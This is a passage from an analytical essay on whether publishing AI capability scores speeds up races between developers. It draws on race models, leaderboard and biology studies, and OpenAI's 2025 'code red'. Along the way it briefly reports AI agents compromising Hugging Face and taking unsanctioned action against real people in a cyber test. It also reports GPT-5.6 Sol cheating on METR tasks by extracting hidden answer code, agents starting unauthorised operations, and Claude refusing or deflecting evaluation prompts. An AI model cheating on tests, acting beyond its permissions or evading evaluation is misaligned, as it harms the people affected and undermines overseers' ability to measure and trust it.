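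State legislators have less access to these private channels. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three of them called for coordinated pacing in September after learning that OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face. They were responding to an incident rather than a test result, but they would not have had access to a confidential capability report sent to Washington.

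Smaller countries face the same difficulty. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 that their AI institutes would share research findings. A country without an institute has less to offer in such an exchange and may have to rely on what others publish. Even large states can misjudge their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. Two states could therefore each believe they would win a war. Better published assessments might reduce this danger, but a misleading score could make it worse.

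Outside scientists can also improve an assessment if they see the evidence. In early 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. The person who ran the process writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to justify its questions in advance, and that for months only a tiny group could discuss the companies' answers. When more people saw the material, they raised many considerations that the group had missed. This is one participant's account, but it compares the same assessment before and after more people could discuss it.

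Secrecy can also hide testers' mistakes. The AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's cyber tests. This would have been easier to keep quiet if the institute had reported only to ministers.

The harder problem for supporters is that publication doesn't guarantee a useful response. *Measuring is not enough anymore* is by someone who built a task for METR's test suite and is now less proud of that work after seeing how people read general capability results. The essay urges researchers to say whom an experiment should inform and what those people will do with the answer. By that standard, a warning to network operators is easier to defend than another ranking of models, which mainly informs customers and competitors.

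In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to inform the public without ranking the four participating companies or inviting comparisons between them. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them highly robust. To secure the companies' participation, METR let them redact non-public information and withdraw without public notice until they approved its use, so the public had to trust METR's judgement about what was missing.

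## What a published score tells a rival

In the race models, every developer learns from publication exactly how capable its rivals are. Developers learn less from an actual score, partly because they already know a good deal about one another.

### What rivals can find out for themselves

Anyone can test a released model. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its staff connected Anthropic's Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts, according to a WIRED report summarised by The Decoder. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaching its terms of service and cut off its access, but said it would still allow benchmarking and safety evaluations. An OpenAI executive quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* called testing other companies' systems "industry standard".

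Such tests are cheap for a large AI company. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of Astra's best run in the standard set-up at about $26,000. A rival that runs its own tests can also choose the tasks it cares about most, which a system card may leave out.

Companies can see each other's products and prices, and they hire each other's researchers. They also learn about each other informally. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell how accurate these leaks and boasts are.

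Testing a rival's model doesn't always work, however. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A rival would have had the same difficulty. Evaluators who work with the developer can avoid it. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, along with the model's raw reasoning. Rivals could learn the results only from what METR published.

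### Models that rivals can't test

A published score should tell a rival most when the model is still internal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release.

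Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's Frontier Risk Report for this gap and model it as the monitoring lag, L. A firm that races in secret while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g) × L, where g is the speed at which safety advances. If g is 1/2, six weeks of secrecy gives a lead of three weeks of full-speed development, and six months gives a lead of three months.

The gap between the models a company sells and its best model could grow. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in the interviews, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee thought companies would use their largest models to train cheaper ones and sell only those. Rivals could then test every model a company sells and still misjudge its best one. These are predictions by a small group, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose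 About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess.

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Rivals can then test the model themselves, so the card mostly saves them time and work. Armstrong and colleagues' comparison of private and public information fits better when the published results are for an internal model, as in METR's study of Anthropic.

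### How far off can a score be?

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

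A rival could draw very different conclusions from these numbers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a score of 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would seem far ahead of both. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the two scores is about 18 months of progress. Even the 95% confidence interval around the lowest estimate, 5 to 40 hours, spans a year of progress. By comparison, models at the top of Epoch AI's index have typically stayed there for about seven weeks.

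METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The written judgement is therefore more useful to a rival than the time horizon.

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. GPT-6 Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower cost, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

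Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the tools its maker built for it. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. This made the improvement look like 92 percentage points, when the like-for-like figure was 55. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that similar features raised Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%.

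Comparisons between companies depend just as much on the harness. TNW gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2% and reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. OpenAI could therefore seem 32 points ahead of Anthropic, or 70 points ahead if someone compared Astra's higher score with Opus 5's lower one. If each model used its best harness, the two would look equal.

Competing models may look level partly because a test can't separate models that get nearly everything right. On MMLU, an older benchmark of exam questions, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Understanding AI considers these differences small enough to be random noise.

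Errors in a test can have the same effect at scores well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. Some tests, for instance, required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned.

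That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others without having seen any answers might score no more than about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so a good model and a much better one could now get very similar scores.

The benchmark could also show a lead that doesn't exist. Its problems and solutions are public, and OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score. A developer whose model had seen more of the answers could therefore appear months ahead even if the model were no better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch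 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed".

### Choosing which score to print

Developers also choose which results to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. On the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. Astra's apparent lead grew from about 10 points to 20 within hours, then fell to 15 by the next day.

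OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes raised Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. But according to the announcement, each score was the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing.

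If random noise in a test has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five otherwise identical runs will score about 3.5 points too high on average. If every company reports its best of five, the comparison between them stays roughly fair, though all their models look more capable than they are. If only one company does, its model will look better relative to its rivals' models than it is.

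### If rivals believe the wrong gap

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such errors can raise the risk of disaster. Two developers with e = 1 and a true gap of 0.4 face a 60% risk if both know the gap. If published scores make the gap look like 0.1 and both believe them, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%, even though the leader could have taken more precautions and still won.

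Now suppose the scores make the gap look like 0.8. The leader raises its safety level to 0.8. If the runner-up stops competing and takes full precautions, the leader still wins and the risk falls to 20%. But in the model's equilibrium, the runner-up tries to stay just behind the leader, which here means taking no precautions. Because the true gap is only 0.4, the runner-up wins by accident and a disaster is certain.

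An exaggerated lead therefore helps only if it discourages the trailing developer. Economists have studied this effect since the 1980s, in the patent-race models that Fudenberg and Koh build on. But a company that exaggerates its scores to impress customers can't count on discouraging its rivals.

These calculations assume that developers take scores at face value. A developer that knew how noisy the scores were would give them less weight, and with enough noise it would know little more about its rivals than if no scores were published. Scores that are too low, like those that are too high, are a problem for rivals trying to coordinate their pace, because a company that was secretly racing could use low scores to hide its progress.

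### From a finished model to the next one

In the race models, capability means how quickly a developer could build the decisive system if it took no precautions. Even an exact score would measure something different, namely a system the developer has already built with the staff, chips and methods it had at the time. A good score is strong evidence that these were adequate, and most of them will still be there for the next project. But a rival can't tell from the score whether the developer has since doubled its computing power or lost the team that built the system.

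The models also assume that one number can represent a developer's capability. Astra was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use when Astra launched, the same as its predecessor and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. A rival trying to predict whether OpenAI or Anthropic would build the better model next could find support for either answer.

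Scores are a better guide to future progress when the finished model helps build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of external use, because a company's use of its best systems for AI research affects what it can release later and how soon. A test of research ability then measures part of what capability means in the race models.

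In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it didn't believe the model would enable fully automated AI research, which should reassure a rival worried about a sudden acceleration. The rival still wouldn't know how much computing power OpenAI was devoting to research with Sol, or whether it was already using a better model.

### News that something is possible

A rival may also change its plans because a result shows that something can be done. Suppose a research project costs 30 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. A company that gives it a 20% chance of success won't start, since the expected return is only 20. If another developer then announces a model with the ability the project was meant to produce, the company might raise its estimate to 60% and begin work, even without knowing the method or how far behind it is.

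Proof that a goal is achievable could attract more effort to it. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out, because each developer's capability is fixed whatever it learns about the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as uncertainty about the research falls. If they are right, such proof could also make a race more decisive, because it removes some of that uncertainty.

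Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 may have been news of this kind. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize expected that even AI systems that could solve an unfamiliar game would need more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A company that shared ARC Prize's expectation would have had good reason to reconsider its research priorities.

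Results that continue a familiar trend probably redirect less research than results that break it. GPT-5.5 took over the UK institute's simulated network soon after Claude Mythos Preview did, but OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before it could have reacted to the earlier result. The two companies' similar progress explains GPT-5.5's success better than imitation does.

Releasing a product proves to rivals that its capabilities are achievable, whether or not the developer publishes an assessment. Publishing an assessment therefore has the most effect of its own when the model is unreleased. Withholding the exact score does little to prevent that effect, because a credible announcement that the model can do something new is enough to prove that it is possible.

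## How competitors behave when they can see the standings

A published score can intensify a race only if competitors react to it. In the race models, developers calculate their best response to a rival's position. Experiments and studies of real contests show how people actually react, but few compare visible standings with hidden ones.

### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the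 other 0.6.

The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, the players saw each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress.

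Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected Unsafe play to depend on people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

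Players with a maximum risk of 10%, a group the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of these players came from South Africa, compared with 23% of those with a maximum risk of 60%, so part of the difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe may be due to who took part.

The lack of difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% is surprising, because the higher risk greatly reduced the points players could expect from playing Unsafe. Two players who always played Unsafe could expect 27 points each at 60% but only 7 at 90%, compared with 59 each if both always played Safe.

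### Following a rival's last move

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, meaning someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance allowed for lasting differences between pairs and gave a coefficient of only 0.28 (p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance). The larger estimate may therefore partly reflect pairs settling into a shared habit rather than players reacting to the last move.

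The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker, despite the paper's title. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of Unsafe play by 26% (p = 0.048). Leaving out each player's first choice shrank the reduction to 21% (p = 0.113), which is not statistically significant. Both figures apply only when both players had just played Safe. Combining the coefficients from the first version gives a different effect for each situation.

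| What the players had just done | Change in the odds of Unsafe play per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| The player played Safe, the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| The player played Unsafe, the rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

After playing Unsafe, people who were further ahead were more likely to play it again. This may be because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders included many people who were inclined to play Unsafe anyway. The rules also gave trailing players an unusual reason to gamble, because they could suffer a setback only if they caught up.

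Every pair could see the standings throughout, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have made players more careful. Players also saw whether their rival had just played Safe or Unsafe, which a capability score doesn't reveal.

The tendency to copy a rival is therefore more relevant to the argument for making rivals' conduct visible. Players tended to copy Safe moves as well as unsafe ones, and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreements rely on responses like this. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring to stop unsafe behaviour from spreading, but they didn't test either.

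### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, used language models as the players. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. The human average was 56%.

GPT-5.4-nano came close to that average, at 54%. But when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 responded to the maximum risk far more sharply than people did, nearly always playing Unsafe when the maximum was low and almost never when it was high.

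Position had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the figures were 63% and 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because players who often chose Unsafe had already moved into the lead. Position hardly affected GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last.

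It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The results show that language models' choices in this game depend heavily on the model and the prompt. They can't show how a company's managers would react to a rival's score.

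The follow-up also shows how far people's behaviour was from what theory predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model in which players copy successful strategies. In its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, whereas people chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model came closer to these results only when its players copied success much less reliably. The race models also assume that developers respond precisely to risk, so there is reason to be similarly cautious about their exact numbers.

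### What a leaderboard adds

Measuring the effect of publication requires comparing contests with and without visible standings. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) makes this comparison for Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Kaggle scores each entry and immediately posts the result on a public leaderboard. The study covers 57 contests, with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of 894 teams each.

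All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without one. They modelled how teams decide whether to submit another entry or quit, fitted the model to the data, and recalculated the teams' choices as if each team could see only its own scores. This is the same comparison between public and private information as in the race models.

Lemus and Marshall estimate that the leaderboard increased the number of entries by 21% and the best score by 1.7%, though it lowered the best score in about a fifth of contests. Stronger teams accounted for most of the extra entries.

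These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, such as that teams don't time their entries strategically. Lemus and Marshall therefore ran 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half to have a leaderboard. Again, the contests with a leaderboard produced more entries and better top scores. Both groups of contests had about the same number of participants, so the leaderboard didn't work by attracting more people.

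The Kaggle results are good evidence that visible standings can increase effort. They are also evidence about quality, but only in the sense of predictive accuracy, which the teams were competing on. The equivalent in AI is a more capable model, not a safer one. Kaggle teams have no safety precautions to give up, and an inaccurate prediction in a contest harms nobody. The results therefore support the claim that publishing scores could speed up AI development, but they don't show whether developers would take less care.

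### Catching up and giving up

A team that learns it is behind may work harder to catch up, or it may give up. Lemus and Marshall found both reactions. For each additional standard deviation between a team's score and the best score, the team was 2.8 percentage points more likely to stop entering. This was mainly true of weaker teams, and being further behind had almost no effect on quitting among teams that reached the top quarter of scores.

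The study also found that just after one team substantially raised the best score, the total number of entries fell by about 2%, but teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more. The 5% figure probably exaggerates how strongly good teams respond, because a team that increased its efforts was more likely to end up in the top ten.

An example with invented numbers shows why the overall effect can go either way. Suppose a team is trailing in a contest with a prize of 100. It is equally likely to be close behind the leader, where another attempt would have a 30% chance of winning, or far behind, where the chance would be 5%. If the team can't see the standings, its average chance is 17.5%, so another attempt has an expected value of 17.5.

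Whether publication increases or reduces a team's effort can depend on what an attempt costs. If an attempt costs 10, a team that can't see the standings carries on, so a leaderboard reduces its effort by making it give up whenever it is far behind. If an attempt costs 20, the team gives up unless a leaderboard shows that it is close, so publication increases its effort.

Lemus and Marshall's estimates fit this pattern. The leaderboard added more entries in contests where each attempt was expensive relative to the prize. It also added more where strong teams' scores varied widely. The lead changes often in those contests, so a trailing team has a better chance of overtaking the leader.

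Results from economic theory are similarly mixed. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2025) shows that in a contest with a fixed end date, a leaderboard can lead to fewer attempts and a worse winning entry. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir) considers contests in which nobody knows at first whether the project is possible. A rival's progress can then encourage competitors who doubted that the project would work, because it is evidence that it can, but it can also discourage those who have fallen behind. The paper suggests that organisers use smaller awards along the way to control how much competitors learn.

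According to *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026), an organiser who wants as much effort as possible should reveal nothing at first and later announce every success immediately. The best policy depends on how the organiser divides the prize. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) finds that if the winner takes everything, announcing success immediately is best for innovation, but that hiding success and sharing the prize can sometimes work better.

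These organisers all want to encourage innovation. People who worry about an AI race may instead want less effort, or at least less haste, but they can use the same reasoning. A published result is most likely to speed up a rival that doubted the goal was possible and now finds itself close behind, and most likely to discourage one that already knew the goal was possible and learns that it has almost no chance of winning.

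A rival that has fallen behind may gamble instead of giving up. Fernández Domingos and Han report that in earlier contest experiments, people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took more of the prize. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that a laggard will also take more risks if it minds losing and still has a reasonable chance of winning. A government that minds losing as much as the United States did after Sputnik has a stronger reason to keep going than a Kaggle team, which can enter another contest.

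### Racing without seeing the rivals

Competitors still race when they can't see the standings. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Teams compete to publish first but can't see how far their rivals have got. The Protein Data Bank, a public database, records when each team collected its data and how well the finished structure fits that data.

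Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite its structure. They compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of this predicted importance. Several teams raced to solve about 6% of the less important proteins, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Teams finished the more important proteins about two and a half months faster, an 11% reduction in time, but the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

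This is the trade-off between speed and care that the race models describe. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Among these groups, quality fell less as importance rose, as one would expect if competition were responsible.

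The researchers also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Scientists who thought it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the most direct evidence here that beliefs about rivals can make people less careful, although scientists may behave differently in the laboratory.

Even a modest penalty for coming second can make people rush. In the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that teams beaten to a discovery are only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. They still receive considerable attention, though less than the winners. AI companies that expect a much larger advantage from being first could feel more pressure than these scientists do.

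Keeping AI scores secret wouldn't remove developers' main reason to hurry. AI companies already know that their rivals are trying to build better models, just as biologists can guess that others are working on an important protein without seeing any results. Hill and Stein argue that secrecy can even keep competition intense, because no team can visibly pull ahead.

However, they had no comparison group of biologists who could see each other's progress, so their study shows that people race when progress is secret, but not whether they would race more or less if it were public. The survey suggests that the effect of making progress public might depend on what a team learned about its rivals. A team that discovered a close rival would probably hurry, while one that discovered it had none could take more time.

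### How well this applies to AI companies

The leading AI companies probably resemble the best Kaggle teams more than the average ones. They have the staff and money to keep going, and their scores are close together. If they react like the best teams, they will try to catch up when a rival publishes a better score. Smaller developers that are far behind are more likely to give up, which might reduce the number of competitors without making the leaders more careful.

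A Kaggle contest also has a deadline, often about three months after it opens, and most teams enter only one contest. AI companies have no final round and compete with the same rivals again with every new model, so they have more chances to respond to each other's conduct, as the players in the simulated race did. These responses could spread caution as well as carelessness, but only if the companies can tell whether their rivals are being careful.

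The people making the decisions also differ. Most Kaggle teams have one member, and the players in the simulated race competed for £2. A company's managers have far more at stake, have more time to think, and must answer to investors, employees and regulators, so they may respond to risk more sensibly than people playing a 20-minute game. They also can't change direction as quickly, because a large training run takes much longer than another Kaggle entry.

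The biggest difference between these cases and AI development is who suffers when something goes wrong. In the simulated race, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In structural biology, hasty work cost other scientists money. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Later teams did, however, recover most of the lost quality. An AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race, and repeating an experiment would not undo that harm.

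Players in the simulated race chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when it could cost them all their earnings in the game. A company that bears only part of the harm it causes has less financial reason to be careful than those players did. But people may be more careful when their mistakes could hurt others, and none of these studies measures which effect is stronger.

The evidence about effort therefore applies to AI companies better than the evidence about safety. Lemus and Marshall found in two ways that visible scores make capable competitors work harder, and there is no obvious reason AI companies would be an exception. The claim that visible scores also make companies cut precautions assumes that the extra competition makes them less careful. Hill and Stein's results make that plausible, but they come from a field where rivals can't see the standings.

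A modified version of the simulated race could test the claim directly. Half the pairs would see each other's progress and half would not, and a setback for one player would also harm the other. No player could be allowed to see whether a rival had played Safe or Unsafe, since a published score doesn't reveal that. Hiding those choices would require adding some luck to each move, because in the original game anyone who sees a rival advance by 1.5 steps knows that it played Unsafe.

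## What AI developers have done after results were published

Companies' reactions to each other's results are harder to interpret than entries in a contest, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done if the results had not been published. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a company can't have built a model in response to a result that came out after the model was finished.

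### Gemini 3 and the "code red" memo

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it received rave reviews and took first place on LMArena, according to the news aggregator Briefly. LMArena is a leaderboard based on votes by visitors, who enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he wanted to put more resources into ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that the model put the company back on top of many closely watched benchmarks.

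*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes OpenAI's code red as a response to Gemini surpassing ChatGPT on key benchmarks. The order of events fits that description, but OpenAI was also losing ground in ways that had little to do with benchmarks. Kahn and colleagues report that Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose 14% to 1.35 billion. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of the corporate market at 27% and Anthropic's at 40%. OpenAI disputes those figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

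Goldman reports that OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion. Altman had warned of "temporary economic headwinds" in an earlier memo about Google's progress, which The Decoder quoted.

OpenAI's sense of emergency predated Gemini 3. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI executives had declared a "code orange" in October and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's growth. By then Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had gone viral, and the Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI was already so worried about users that it would probably have reacted to a strong new Google model whether or not a leaderboard ranked it first.

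### What the memo asked for

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and easier to personalise. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* adds that he made image generation a priority after Nano Banana's success. These changes would do little to raise a model's score in mathematics or programming.

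But Altman did mention one leaderboard in the memo. His top priority was to improve the model by making better use of "user signals", meaning data on which answers people prefer. One example he gave was that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Since LMArena measures what people prefer, he may have wanted first place as proof that users were happier, or he may have wanted it for its own sake, because customers and journalists watch the ranking.

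The Journal also described the code red as a choice to put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of research, and suggested that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can outthink people at almost any task. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the two aims didn't conflict. If the Journal is right, though, OpenAI sped up in the consumer market partly by slowing down in the race that the formal models describe, where the prize is a decisive system.

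OpenAI executives have since played down the episode. Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's metrics less than he feared and that the code red would end by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen describes code reds as a way to focus staff on one topic. Earlier ones dealt with the Chinese developer DeepSeek and with Anthropic's Claude. Altman expects one or two a year "for a long time", according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times*.

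Rivals' launches regularly change what OpenAI works on, but it is much less clear whether their scores have a separate effect. Google declared a code red in 2022 after ChatGPT launched, when it worried that a popular product could threaten its search business.

### Did OpenAI bring GPT-5.2 forward?

Tom Warren of The Verge, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, heard that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the launch up to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. The model came out on 11 December. The Journal reports that executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve it.

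Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, gave a different account at the launch. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes her as saying that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version must have existed before the memo.

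These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Simo denied that the code red determined the launch date, which leaves open whether competition did. A company can also release a finished model early without having built it faster. If Warren's source was right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, because it had originally planned to launch later in December.

That is fairly good evidence that competitive pressure can bring a release forward, but weaker evidence that safety suffered. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, and the Journal doesn't say they were worried about safety tests. Simo said GPT-5.2 improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", but this was the company's assessment of its own product.

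The effect of Gemini 3's scores is also hard to separate from the effect of the model itself. Google released both together, so OpenAI could try the model on the day it read the scores. If the scores had a separate effect, it was probably through customers and investors, who knew less about the model than OpenAI did. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in "raw performance", it would destroy OpenAI's business of selling model access to other companies. When customers choose a supplier by its scores, the developer in second place loses sales, even if it already knew it was second.

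The race models don't include customers, so they leave out this effect, which supports the view that publication intensifies competition. Its strength depends on how buyers choose. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, announced that he was giving up ChatGPT after two hours with Gemini 3, which suggests that he was judging the product rather than its rank. Ajay Agrawal, who studies the economics of AI, told Fortune that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into products they already used.

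### Rivals' answers to Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because most of Anthropic's competitors couldn't try it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. It reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* counts 11 organisations with access, and a month later, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) puts the number at about 40. Google was one of them, so at least one rival didn't have to rely on what Anthropic published.

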